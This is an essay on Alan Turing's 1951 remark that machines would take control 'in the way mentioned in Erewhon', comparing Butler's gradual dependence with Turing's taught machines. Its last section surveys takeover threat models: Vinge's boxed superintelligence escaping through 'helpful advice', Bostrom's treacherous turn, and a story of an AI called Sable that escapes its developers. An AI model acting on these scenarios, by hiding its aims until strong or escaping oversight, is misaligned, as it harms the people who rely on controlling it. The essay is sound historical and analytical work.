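If his mother remembered correctly, Turing had known *Erewhon* for about twenty years when he gave the lecture. He had also listed the novel in a 1950 publication. It is harder to say how much of his thinking about machines came from it, because most of the supposed evidence is resemblances, many of which could have another source.

### His mother's memoir and his own bibliography

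In her 1959 memoir *Alan M. Turing*, Sara Turing wrote that her son read some fiction in his late teens (about 1929 to 1932) and was particularly fond of Dickens's *The Pickwick Papers* and of *Erewhon*. She added that *Erewhon* "possibly set him to think about the construction of an actual intelligent machine".

Turing's mother is a reliable source on what he read, even after nearly thirty years, but a less reliable one on where his ideas came from, and her "possibly" suggests that she was guessing. She may also have inferred the connection from his published work, which had mentioned *Erewhon* by then. Her remark appears in a chapter about his relaxations, not in the one about his broadcasts and intelligent machinery.

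*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), a paper in the philosophical journal *Mind*, gives some support to his mother's memory, because it refers to both of the books she named. In it Turing proposed the imitation game, now usually called the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. In one of his sample conversations the interrogator asks whether Mr Pickwick reminds the witness of Christmas, and the paper's bibliography includes *Erewhon*.

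The entry for Butler gives "Erewhon, London, 1865", then chapters 23, 24 and 25 and the title "The Book of the Machines". The chapters are right, but the date is seven years too early. Turing may have taken it from the preface to the 1901 edition, where Butler mentions an expanded version of his machine letter that he published in London in 1865, or he may simply have made a mistake. The chapter numbers suggest that he had looked at a copy rather than relying on what he remembered from his teens.

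Turing lists Butler in the paper's nine-entry bibliography but never mentions him elsewhere in it. He names every other author listed there somewhere in the text or footnotes. For example, he quotes the physicist Douglas Hartree on whether a machine could learn, and answers a speech by the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. Turing may have cut a sentence that referred to Butler, or simply thought readers would enjoy the chapters. The entry shows that by 1950 he considered the Book of the Machines relevant to whether machines can think, but not which of his own arguments he connected with it.

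### A friend and an opponent

In 1948 Cambridge University Press published a book on Butler by the literary critic P. N. Furbank. Furbank met Turing at the end of that summer and became one of his two closest friends, and Turing chose him as his literary executor. In *Irony with a Point*, Gonçalves (2023) uses the friendship to argue that Butler influenced Turing. He holds that Turing's jokes about machines were satire with a serious purpose, and that Butler was one of the models for them.

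For about three years before the lecture, Turing had a friend, Furbank, who knew Butler's work thoroughly. We don't know from this what they said about it, and Furbank cannot have introduced Turing to *Erewhon* if Sara Turing was right. He probably also came too late to influence Turing's first comparison of machines with a rival species, in the report "Intelligent Machinery", which Copeland says Turing completed in the summer of 1948. Furbank could still have prompted Turing to look at *Erewhon* again, which might explain why Turing named it in 1950 and 1951 but not in the report.

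The other piece of circumstantial evidence comes from Jefferson, who disliked Turing's ideas. On 9 June 1949 he said in a public lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. *The Times* reported this and asked Turing for a reply, which it printed on 11 June. Turing saw no reason why machines should not enter any field of the human intellect and "eventually compete on equal terms". He thought the comparison with sonnets a little unfair, because another machine would be a better judge of a sonnet written by a machine. McCarty (2021) points out in *a shadow and a foretaste* that the opening sentence of this reply, about "a foretaste of what is to come", is now on the British £50 note.

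Three days later *The Times* published a letter from Dom Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk at Downside Abbey. He urged responsible scientists to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme and wanted people who believed in human freedom to ask how far the country's rulers shared Turing's opinions. Even "dialectical materialists" (Marxists), he wrote, would feel obliged to guard themselves, "like Butler's Erewhonians, against the possible hostility of the machines".

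Trethowan had therefore compared Turing's machines with Butler's more than two years before Turing's lecture did. Turing probably saw the letter, since it attacked him by name in the newspaper that had just interviewed him. If he did, his closing sentence in 1951 may have been partly a reply. Trethowan mentioned the Erewhonians because they protected themselves, whereas Turing mentioned the novel for what the machines would do. Trethowan did not remember the book very exactly. Its treatise writer says machines bear people no malice for scrapping them, and he fears their usefulness more than their hostility.

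The letter also shows how well known the novel was. Trethowan didn't need to tell newspaper readers who the Erewhonians were, and Gonçalves mentions that the BBC broadcast a talk on *Erewhon* by George Orwell for schools in June 1945. An educated person in Britain could easily refer to the book without having thought about it much, so Turing's mention of it is weaker evidence of a special debt to Butler than a computer scientist's mention would be today.

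### Passages that resemble Butler

Several of Turing's arguments from these years resemble ones in the Book of the Machines. The resemblance is weak evidence that he took them from Butler, particularly in his case. Copeland quotes Max Newman, who had brought Turing to Manchester, as saying that Turing "found it hard to use the work of others" and preferred to work things out for himself.

Turing (1947), in *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, told the London Mathematical Society about the computer he was designing, the Automatic Computing Engine. He divided the people who would work with it into masters, who would write its instructions, and servants, who would feed it cards when it called for them, fix its faults and in effect serve as its limbs. These servants are very like the treatise writer's stokers, who cook for their engines. Turing's description of people as a machine's limbs also reverses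 Butler's description of machines as the limbs of people.

Turing could have found his masters and servants in any computing laboratory, where somebody had to write the instructions and somebody had to load the cards. He could also have found them in government. Gonçalves cites the historian Jon Agar, who thinks Turing's computer threatened the "masters" of the post-war civil service by blurring the line between those who gave orders and those who followed them. Turing expected the computer to take over the servants' work in time and then the masters', and he suspected that the masters would protect their jobs by surrounding their work with mystery. The treatise writer expects engines to do without the driver's ears one day, but he doesn't mention programmers guarding their trade. Turing's remark about the masters has more to do with people he had worked with.

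The 1948 report is closer to Butler. Turing wrote it for Sir Charles Darwin, the director of the National Physical Laboratory and a grandson of the naturalist. Darwin called it a "schoolboy's essay" and thought it unfit to publish. Turing began by listing objections to intelligent machinery. One was that people are unwilling to admit that mankind can have "any rivals in intellectual power", and he thought that intellectuals had the most to lose. He compared the prospect of such rivals with the possibility that another animal species might supersede us, which he called almost as disagreeable and, in theory, indisputable. He considered the objection purely emotional and thought that arguing against it was not much use, though building the machines would probably have some effect.

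Gonçalves regards this as Turing's first statement of the central idea of the Book of the Machines, because it treats machines as a species that might overtake ours. Butler had asked in 1863 what would succeed man in the supremacy of the earth. But anyone who accepts that human beings evolved can see that something else might evolve beyond them, and H. G. Wells had speculated about this in the 1890s. Turing also does not say that people would breed these rivals or come to depend on them, the ideas that distinguish Butler's account.

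In his radio talk of May 1951, Turing returned to this comparison and chose the pig and the rat as the species that might overtake us. He said nobody worries about them because we have lived with them for so long "without their intelligence much increasing", but he thought the danger from machines was much closer. The treatise writer also contrasts fast-changing machines with slow-changing animals. This resemblance is more specific than the general idea of a successor, although the contrast is fairly obvious.

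The 1950 paper turned the objection about rivals into what Turing called the "Heads in the Sand" objection, that thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe they are impossible. He replied that we like to think of mankind as necessarily superior, because then there is no danger of losing our "commanding position". He thought this called for consolation rather than refutation, and suggested that perhaps people should look for it in "the transmigration of souls". The joke may be that people who mind being inferior to machines can hope to be reborn as machines. In *Erewhon*, people content with the machines' future rule expect a few passionate spirits to curse their fate at not having been born steam engines.

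Like the people Turing accused of having their heads in the sand, the treatise writer hates the idea that anything might surpass mankind. But they inferred from their horror that it could not happen, whereas he concludes that people should destroy their engines while they still can. Turing's targets are more like the observer in the treatise who looks at the cooling earth and is sure that nothing conscious could ever come from it.

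Turing describes a similar observer when he discusses people who say that no machine will ever fall in love, be kind or do something really new. Such a person, he says, has seen thousands of machines, all ugly and each useful for only one narrow purpose, and concludes that all machines must be like this. Turing thought these limitations came mostly from the very small storage capacity of existing machines. The treatise writer likewise says that machines handle dilemmas badly only because they are in their infancy. But Turing also gives his own source for the argument. A few years earlier, he says, people who had heard very little of digital computers were incredulous when told what the machines could do without being told how they worked.

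Some of the resemblance comes from a common source, Laplace. The treatise writer claims that complete knowledge of the past and present would let us see the future. Turing says much the same of digital computers, whose next state always follows from their present state and input, and he names Laplace, so he didn't need Butler for this idea.

Gonçalves goes further than the evidence allows in two places. He compares the imitation game with Butler's clockwork mouse, which might be lifelike enough to deceive us. But Butler wrote about the mouse in *Unconscious Memory*, and of Butler's books, both Sara Turing and the bibliography mention only *Erewhon*. Furbank discussed that part of Butler's work, so Turing could have learned of it from him, but the date is a problem because Copeland finds a restricted form of the imitation game already in the 1948 report. Gonçalves also thinks Butler's influence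 explains why Turing's machines could be kind, fall in love and enjoy strawberries and cream. But Turing took that list from things his critics said a machine could never do, and he thought any attempt to make one enjoy strawberries and cream would be "idiotic". He used the phrase "possibilities of the near future" for a machine that could help to write and improve its own programmes.

### The child machine

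Turing discussed evolution at more length in the last part of the 1950 paper, where he asked how to write a programme that could play the imitation game well. He thought it would need no more than about 10⁹ binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of programme a day, so he estimated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might do it, "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket". The arithmetic is right if they work every day of the year. He wanted a faster method.

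Turing reasoned that an adult's mind results from its state at birth, its education and its other experience. One could therefore programme a child's mind and educate it instead of programming an adult's. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and so would need only a short programme. He assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child. He thought it would need private lessons because children at school would make fun of it.

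The teacher would use signals for reward and punishment. A punishment would make the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done, and a reward would make it more likely to. Turing pointed out that this does not require the machine to have feelings. He had taught one such machine a few things, but by methods too unorthodox for him to call the experiment a success.

Rewards and punishments are a very slow way to teach. Turing noted that, roughly, a pupil who learns only from them cannot receive more information than the number of rewards and punishments he gets. A boy who had to discover the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be very sore by the end. So the teacher would also need an "unemotional" channel, a language for stating facts and giving orders. Once the machine had learned to obey orders through rewards and punishments, it would need far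 fewer of either.

Turing described learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher. The machine tries things, partly at random, and the teacher's responses determine which it repeats. In this sense teaching is a kind of selection. To compare random and systematic search, he used the problem of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A systematic searcher who starts at 51 and works upwards reaches the only answer, 81, on the 31st try, while one who picks numbers at random needs about 150 tries on average. But Turing thought that very many forms of behaviour would satisfy a teacher, so random search would do better in learning. He noted that evolution also searches this way, since it cannot keep a list of the gene combinations it has already tried.

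Turing did not expect to find a good design for the child machine at the first attempt. The experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing set out the "obvious connection" between this process and evolution in three lines, which the table below compares with Butler's account.

| Evolution of living things | Turing's child machine | Butler's machines |
|---|---|---|
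| Hereditary material | Structure of the child machine | Older machines, which makers copy |
| Mutations | Changes to that structure | Inventors' improvements |
| Natural selection | Judgment of the experimenter | Choices of the people who use machines |

Turing's scheme therefore involves two kinds of selection. A teacher selects among one machine's actions, and an experimenter selects among machines by how well they respond to teaching. Only the structure passes to the next machine, which has to be taught from the beginning.

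Turing expected the search for a good child machine to be faster than evolution because he thought the survival of the fittest was "a slow method for measuring advantages" and an intelligent experimenter could measure them sooner. A trait that slightly increases the number of offspring takes dozens of generations to spread through a population. An experimenter who finds that one child machine learns a tenth faster than another can keep the better one and scrap the other at once.

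His other reason was that an experimenter doesn't have to wait for lucky mutations. If he can trace a weakness to its cause, he can probably think of a change that will cure it. Suppose that a machine has 1,000 parts, that one of them is faulty, and that one in ten possible changes to that part would mend it. Changes made at random would take 10,000 tries on average to mend the machine, but someone who knew which part was faulty would need about ten. (These numbers are invented.)

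The second reason depends on the experimenter understanding the machine, but a little later Turing says that the teacher will often be "very largely ignorant" of what is going on inside it. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because he expected the ignorance to be greatest late in the education of a machine whose basic design people had already tested well. But an experimenter who judges designs by how well the machines learn has to look at educated machines, and may find it hard to tell whether a fault comes from the design or the lessons. If so, he would have to rely more on trial and error, and would lose some of the speed Turing expected.

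The table is the closest Turing came in 1950 to Butler's human selection, since in both cases people's judgment takes the place of nature. Butler said explicitly that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for animals and plants, but he said it in the 1863 letter, and Turing listed only the novel. Darwin's discussion of breeders is at least as likely a source. "Mutations" and "hereditary material" are terms from twentieth-century genetics, not from Butler.

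Turing also drew on his own earlier work. Copeland points out that Turing had discussed "genetical or evolutionary search" in the 1948 report, as one example of his idea that intellectual activity consists mainly of searching. In the same report he compared an infant's cortex to a network of simple elements joined more or less at random, which a teacher could organise by interfering with it. The child machine grew out of these ideas and would make sense without Butler.

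The experimenter also chooses much more deliberately than the people in the Book of the Machines. He wants an intelligent machine and selects for intelligence, whereas Butler's mill owners want cheaper cloth and do not intend to produce a race of masters. Turing explains in his three lines how to build a clever machine, but he does not discuss in the paper whether such a machine might also become hard to do without. If he had a particular passage in mind when he put Butler in the bibliography, it was probably this one, because he does not describe machines evolving through human choice anywhere else in the paper.

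## What Turing's reference to Erewhon says, and where he departs from Butler

Turing said that machines would take control "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*". He may have meant the manner of the takeover, in which people come to depend on useful machines until they end up serving the machines. He may have meant only the outcome, with machines in control. Or he may have been thinking of the Erewhonians' fear of their engines, and teasing people who felt the same about computers.

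If Turing meant that machines would take control in the manner Butler describes, he predicted a slow and peaceful loss of control. If he was referring only to the outcome, he either had no view about how it would happen or didn't share it. If he was teasing, he may not have been predicting anything.

### What the wording allows

The word "way" is the best evidence that Turing meant how Butler's machines take control, and not only that they do. Someone who cared only about the result could have said "as in *Erewhon*". Turing had also listed the three "Book of the Machines" chapters by number in a 1950 bibliography, so he knew that the novel contained an argument as well as a story. The rest of his sentence fits Butler too. Turing said the machines would "take control", whereas a speaker thinking of Čapek's robots might have said they would kill people, and "at some stage" doesn't sound like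 a reference to a battle on a particular day.

The manner reading also fills a gap in Turing's argument. He writes "therefore" without explaining why people would obey machines, and Butler's mill owners and stokers show why they would. But this shows only that the argument needs such a step, not that Turing meant to take it from Butler, since he may not have noticed the gap.

In ordinary speech, "in the way that" often just means "as". Someone who says their house will burn down in the way that happens in *Jane Eyre* may mean that a mad relative will set fire to it, or only that it will be destroyed. "Mentioned" is also a weak word for three chapters of argument. If Turing had wanted people to think about how the machines win, he would more naturally have written "described" or "explained".

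Turing was there to start a discussion, and the panel's regular members included Newman, the mathematician Peter Hilton and the philosopher Michael Polanyi. They would have known *Erewhon* as the book about a country that got rid of its machines for fear of them, as readers of *The Times* evidently did. Few people remember the colliers and the red clover, so Turing would have had to remind his listeners of that part of the book if he had needed it.

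People who cite Butler today often repeat his prediction that machines will take over but leave out how he thought it would happen, even with the text in front of them. Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863* prints the whole letter, but says Butler thought "hostile creatures" would succeed man. The title of Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom* is just as grim, though the post quotes the passage in which Butler supposes that the machines will treat us kindly because they will need us. Turing, who mentions *Erewhon* in the last line of his talk, could easily have used the novel just as loosely.

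### The lecture beside the novel

If Turing meant Butler's manner of takeover, the rest of the lecture ought to resemble Butler's account. On most points it doesn't.

| | Butler's machines | Turing's machines in the lecture |
|---|---|---|
| How they improve | People keep and copy the most useful | A schoolmaster teaches each one, and chance plays a part |
| What they become better at | Their work, with less and less human help | Thinking |
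| Death | They die, but not in every part at once | They do not die |
| Talk | Signals now, speech one day | Conversation that sharpens their wits |
| Pace | Ten thousand years or more | "Not long" once machine thinking has started |
| Why people cannot resist | Their food, work and numbers depend on machines | Turing does not say |
| What people do | Feed, mend and breed machines | Try to keep up with them |

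The difference in pace counts most against the manner reading, though it is smaller than it looks. Turing's "it would not take long" referred to machines outstripping our intelligence. He didn't say how long they would then need to take control, so that step could still be slow.

Turing's radio talk of May 1951 leaves less room for this. He said that the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next millennium, while the contented Erewhonians allowed ten thousand years. At the invented rate used earlier, 1 per cent of the remaining decisions in each generation, people would need all ten thousand years to give up nearly everything. To reach the same point in a thousand years, or 40 generations, each generation would have to hand over nearly 10 per cent of the remaining decisions. Somebody who lived for 75 years would see about a quarter of the decisions go. People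 might accept that, but they would notice it, and the treatise writer's "imperceptible approaches" depend on nobody noticing.

Death matters for different reasons in the two accounts. An engine in Butler's letter has only parts to lose, whereas Turing's machine would also lose its education. In his 1948 report, as Gonçalves points out, Turing estimated that educating a human being may take twenty years or more. When a scholar dies, most of that education is lost, and his successor has to start from the beginning. A machine that doesn't die needs to be educated only once and can keep adding to what it knows.

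Conversation between machines is the closest match between the two texts. The treatise writer expects the locomotive's whistle to develop into speech as complicated as ours, which would free machines from depending on human ears. Turing's machines talk to become cleverer, as scholars do. He mentions this while comparing them with scholars, so he could have got the idea from academic life rather than from Butler.

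Butler's machines are bred through thousands of purchases, and a mill owner who knows what his own engine does can't know what all those purchases will add up to. Turing's machines are taught, and the schoolmaster may not be able to foresee what even a single pupil will become. Turing wanted this unpredictability. He said that arranging a machine's lessons to build up a structure planned beforehand would be "a gross form of cheating", almost as bad as hiding a man inside. Gonçalves (2024), in *Passed the Turing Test*, treats this as central to what Turing would have accepted as proof of a thinking machine. It means that the machine's makers must give up some control over it from the start if it is to be intelligent at all.

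The lecture leaves out the whole middle of Butler's story. Nobody in it depends on machines for food or wages, stokes or mends them, or consents to their control. In 1947 Turing had described the servants who would feed cards to his computer, but he did not use that material here. He comes closest to it when he says that intellectuals would be busy trying to keep up with the machines, though they seem to be doing so for their own self-respect.

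Turing thought of machines as pupils who outgrow their teachers, whereas Butler's are servants who become masters. He also expected people to be fond of them. Newman remembered him imagining proud owners telling each other what a funny thing "my machine" had said that morning, as parents do about a little boy. If Turing had a particular kind of takeover in mind, it could have been one in which machines take over as the young do from the old, having learned everything their elders can teach them and kept on learning. He never says so, but this idea, which owes nothing to Butler, would explain how he could predict the loss of control so cheerfully.

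### The radio talk of May 1951

Turing had discussed the same prospect in a BBC talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, at least five months before the lecture. There he mainly defended the view that it was "not altogether unreasonable" to call digital computers brains. He argued that if any machine deserves to be called a brain, a digital computer does, because one with enough storage and speed and the right programme can imitate any other machine of a very wide class.

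He then asked where it would leave us if a machine thought more intelligently than we do. People might keep machines subservient by turning off the power "at strategic moments", he said, but they would "feel greatly humbled" as a species. So in May he could imagine machines that were cleverer than people but did not rule them.

Turing writes as if people could keep switching the machines off, though their pride would suffer. The writer of the treatise in Butler's novel argues that people would starve if they turned off the steam.

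This makes the "therefore" in the lecture more puzzling. If Turing knew that the cleverer party need not be in control, he must have had some further reason to expect the machines to take control, and *Erewhon* contains one. This is the best indirect argument for the manner reading. But he had introduced the switch with the words "Even if we could", so he may have doubted that it would work. In that case he did not need Butler's reasoning to conclude that cleverer machines would take control.

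The talk is also the best guide to how seriously Turing took the danger, which he called "remote but not astronomically remote" and "certainly something which can give us anxiety". He said that speakers on this subject customarily offer a grain of comfort by naming some human characteristic that no machine could ever imitate. "I cannot offer any such comfort", he said, because he believed there were no such limits. He hoped that nobody would put great effort into giving machines human bodies, since the results would have something of the unpleasantness of artificial flowers.

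### Whether he was joking

The Oxford University Press post *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (2018) concludes that Turing was making fun of the frightening newspaper stories of his time about computers, and that he signalled this by citing a satirical novel. One newspaper said that "the controlled monster" would become "the monster in control". Others predicted that people would be reduced to pushing buttons for an "aristocracy of super-minds". When a pilot version of Turing's computer went on show, the press found it nearly as frightening as the atom bomb.

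The philosopher Diane Proudfoot took much the same view in a 2015 essay on what she called AI panic, which Gonçalves quotes. She wrote that Turing, following Butler, "poked fun at the fear of out-of-control AI". She called the mockery gentle but said it had "a serious edge", because Turing seemed almost to welcome the humbling of the human race.

The paragraph does contain jokes, about Galileo and about intellectuals afraid for their jobs. The second fits the novel, where the campaign against machines is the work of the professor who wrote the treatise. A good part of Turing's panel were professors too. Polanyi had already argued with Turing about minds and machines at Manchester in December 1949, on what another guest called an "amusing evening". If Turing took his wrong date for the novel from the 1901 preface, he had in the same volume Butler's own statement that the machine chapters were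 an example of specious analogy, and he might have enjoyed ending a "heretical" lecture by citing them anyway.

The grammar of Turing's sentence, however, counts against the teasing reading. The phrase "in the way that is mentioned" describes how the machines take control, and the sentence doesn't mention anyone being afraid. If Turing had wanted to laugh at frightened people, he would have had to mention them, as Trethowan did in his letter to *The Times*.

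The post's argument is also weak because radio listeners in May could not have relied on a reference to *Erewhon* in the later lecture to interpret the remark about the pig and the rat. The post quotes Turing as calling the prospect of being superseded "remote" but leaves out the other half of his phrase. Proudfoot's "following Butler" is doubtful too, because by Butler's account his target was a work of theology rather than people who feared machines.

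Turing laughed at the people he accused of having their heads in the sand, but not at the danger. Someone can reject their reasoning and still think that the machines are coming and that people have something to lose.

Turing wrote about machines in a similar spirit in private, when he had no audience to tease. In about June 1951 he replied to Beatrice Worsley, a computer pioneer who had asked him about machines and brains. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) prints the letter from the Smithsonian's archives. Turing told her that any attempt to draw a sharp line between what a machine and a brain can do would fail, and that a thinking machine would not be a man but "another species of the thinking genus". He also wrote that it might need more storage than we would ever have, and that even with enough storage we might not find the right programme. So he probably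 meant it when he asked his listeners to assume "for the sake of argument" that thinking machines were possible. He was unsure whether they would come, but from the letter he doesn't seem to have thought the idea silly.

Copeland calls the lecture's ending a vision of the future that is "now hackneyed", and adds, "No doubt this is comic-strip stuff." Gonçalves thinks he is suggesting that we read the remarks as childish comedy. Copeland may mean only that films and comics have since worn the idea out, though newspapers were already doing so by 1951. In either case he is judging the prediction. His summary stops at "take control", where the reference to Butler begins, so it doesn't explain what the reference means.

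Gonçalves himself thinks that Turing was joking with a purpose, and that his targets were intellectuals who would sacrifice independent thought to keep their power. Turing hoped that machines would do to their work what earlier machines had done to manual work, and so turn them into ordinary people. Gonçalves compares him with the philosopher David Hume, who used irony to say things about religion that his readers would not have tolerated if he had said them plainly. Turing's title suggests that he also expected his opinion to need protection. Denis Williams, a friend from his Cambridge college, remembered that "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled" in him. Reading anyone this way is risky, though, because every joke can then count as evidence that the speaker is serious.

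Gonçalves's account fits the paragraph well until its last sentence. He believes that Turing wanted learning machines to spread power more widely, with each one raised by a private person rather than a state or a large corporation. But in that sentence Turing says we must expect the machines to take control, and his "we" includes people who were not professors. Gonçalves takes a broader view in *Passed the Turing Test*, where he describes Turing's vision as partly a warning about the over-dominant place of human beings in nature. That reading fits the last sentence better, and it's close to what Turing said in May about being humbled as a species.

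### Turing as a forecaster of danger

Other writers take Turing's prediction literally. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell tries to explain why the arrival of an intelligence much greater than ours might be the last event in human history, and how to make sure that it isn't. He imagines an alien civilisation writing to say that it will arrive in thirty to fifty years, and humanity replying with an out-of-office message. Turing had expected great opposition to thinking machines, but Russell was troubled by how little reaction there had been.

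Russell gave a talk on Turing's prediction at Oxford on 27 February 2025. According to the abstract in the University of Oxford's *Institute for Ethics in AI Colloquium* (2025), he argued that Turing was right to express concern but wrong to think that doom is inevitable. *TASRA* (2023), a survey of large-scale risks from AI that Russell wrote with Andrew Critch, counts both of Turing's 1951 texts as warnings. It places them between Butler's letter and a 1960 article by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who worried that the purpose put into a machine might not be the one people really wanted.

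Turing did not speak of doom or recommend precautions, and his prediction depends on thinking machines being possible and on somebody building them. About a year earlier, he had ended his paper in *Mind* by hoping that machines would eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields, and by discussing where to begin. In the lecture he made a forecast, and only the May talk, in which he expressed anxiety and offered no comfort, comes close to a warning. *Prospect*, which mentions the ban on machines in *Erewhon* when discussing the citation, also questions whether Turing was expressing fear.

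Russell does give a reason for Turing's "therefore" that does not involve dependence. In a passage that Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* quotes, he says that people control their surroundings and other species because they are more intelligent. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of the gorilla accidentally produced the line that led to us, and the gorillas' future now depends on what we do. If greater intelligence generally brings control, Turing did not need Butler's argument about stokers, and the remark about the pig and the rat suggests that he was thinking this way. But gorillas never had a switch to turn us off, and they did not choose which human beings to breed from. People have had both advantages over machines, and explaining how they could lose them requires something like the treatise writer's argument.

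Which reading we choose affects what would count as a remedy. In the Oxford abstract, Russell proposes a mathematical scheme he calls assistance games, in which the machine aims to satisfy people's wishes without assuming that it already knows them. This is a sensible answer to the danger of a clever machine whose aims conflict with ours. It is less obviously an answer to the treatise writer, who feared machines that served people well and might have thought a perfect assistant the most dangerous machine of all. Russell could reply that the machine should also respect people's wish to run their own affairs, but that would work only as long as they had the wish, and the contented Erewhonians were already losing it.

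### Which reading fits best

Turing most likely cited Erewhon only for the outcome it describes, machines taking control, and not for Butler's account of how that would happen. This reading doesn't require him to have meant anything he left unsaid. He gave his own reasons for expecting machines to get ahead, which differ from Butler's at nearly every point, and he mentioned the novel only after drawing his conclusion. Odds of about two to one over the reading that he also meant Butler's account seem fair. They can't be much longer, because they rest largely on his silence about human dependence on machines, and he had no room to discuss that in the last sentence of a short talk.

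Turing was probably also teasing somebody, and he could have done so whichever of the other two things he meant. But there is very little evidence that he didn't mean the prediction, and he had said much the same on the radio in May without citing a comic novel. The panel would have discussed the lecture immediately afterwards. If the BBC's recording or a transcript ever turns up, it may include somebody asking him what "way" he meant.

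## How sudden takeover by a superintelligence differs from Butler's account

The best-known later forecasts of machines taking control do not follow *Erewhon*. They describe a machine clever enough to design a cleverer one, which soon passes all human ability and takes power before people can respond. The idea came from the mathematician I. J. Good. In a passage reproduced on the reading site Bookmate, the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that Good was chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team and may have been the first to set out the essentials of this scenario.

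### The intelligence explosion

Good published the argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. He wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. People would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century.

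I. J. Good gave the machine the job of improving machines, which a human experimenter does in Turing's plan for the child machine. In Butler's account, people never hand over this job. They go on choosing which machines to copy even after they have become the machines' servants.

Good argued for building an ultra-intelligent machine rather than warning against it. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* includes his statement that "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." His confidence depends on an unstated assumption about how much each machine improves on the last. If people built a machine 10 per cent cleverer than themselves, it built one 1 per cent cleverer than itself, that one managed only 0.1 per cent, and the gains kept shrinking at that rate, the improvements would go on for ever without getting 12 per cent above human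 level. David Chalmers, a philosopher who restated Good's argument in 2010, supplied the missing premise that an increase in intelligence brings a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent machines.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) turned the argument into a forecast. He told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Animals, he said, often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying things out in their heads. A machine could run such trials much faster still. Butler had already said that human selection acts more promptly than natural selection, and Vinge added that machines could outpace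 people in turn. He expected "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", perhaps within a month or two of the first superhumanly intelligent machine, or within a day or two.

Vinge did not think a ban would work. He mentioned a fictional law, from *Dune*, against making "a machine in the form of the mind of man", but argued that every advance in automation brings such advantages in trade and war that forbidding it "merely assures that someone else will get them first". The treatise writer makes the same argument about mill owners. Erewhon kept its ban, but a mountain range isolated it from other countries.

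Vinge thought locking the machine up was no more practical. He asked readers to imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Ten years of the prisoner's thinking would take about five minutes of the masters' time, and Vinge had little doubt that over some years the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. He also thought extinction might not be the most frightening outcome, given the different ways people treat animals, a comparison the contented Erewhonians found reassuring.

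### One machine ahead of the rest

Bostrom set out the argument systematically in *Superintelligence* (2014). He used "takeoff" for the transition from roughly human-level machines to superintelligence. It could be slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) or fast (days or less), and he thought a slow takeoff was unlikely.

His first reason for expecting speed is the way we judge intelligence. A machine may look stupid for years because we compare it with people. The gap between a dull person and a brilliant one is small beside the gap between a mouse and a human being, though it seems enormous to us, so a machine that has crossed the larger gap may cross the smaller one quickly. By then, computers may be more powerful than they need to be, with only one idea missing from the software. When somebody finds that idea, all that power becomes useful at once. The new system could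 be copied onto every machine its owners have, read most of what people have written, and start improving itself.

Bostrom cared about speed mainly because of the lead it would give. A project that finished its takeoff before any rival had begun might gain what he called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. A machine whose aims conflicted with its makers' would have good reason to behave well while it was weak and to turn on them only when it could win. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. The takeover would seem sudden to the people involved even if the machine had been preparing for years.

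In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that engineers train modern AI systems rather than designing them part by part, so nobody can choose what a superintelligence would end up wanting. Whatever it wanted, people would probably be in its way, because they use resources it could use and might switch it off or build a rival. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know how it would win, just as someone playing chess against the best program can predict that he will lose but not how.

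Their illustrative story partly resembles Butler's account. An AI called Sable escapes from its developers but still needs people to keep factories and power stations running. It spreads a disease that leaves people relying on AI for treatment, while robots take over more of their work. People come to depend on the machine, as in *Erewhon*, but here the machine deliberately causes this dependence. The argument strictly requires only a machine that plans much better than people do, whether or not an intelligence explosion produced it.

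### How effort and resistance set the pace

Bostrom summed up the question of speed in one relation:

Rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ resistance to improvement

Effort is the skilled work that people or machines put into improving a system, and resistance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom calls them optimization power and recalcitrance.

In an example with invented numbers, a system starts with a capability of 1 and a resistance to improvement of 10. If people apply a steady effort of 1 a year, its capability rises by 0.1 a year. If instead the system improves itself, with an effort equal to its own capability, its capability grows exponentially, like money at compound interest. If its resistance also halves each time its capability doubles, its capability after t years is 10 ÷ (10 − t), which grows without limit as t approaches 10.

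| | After 5 years | After 9 years | After 10 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady human effort | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2 | 6 |
| Self-improvement, constant resistance | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.7 | about 148 |
| Self-improvement, falling resistance | 2 | 10 | infinite | |

Butler's machines improve through steady human effort, because even a lathe that cuts the parts of a better lathe is following a person's design. Since Good, writers have disputed whether machines will take over the designing and, if they do, what kind of self-improvement will follow.

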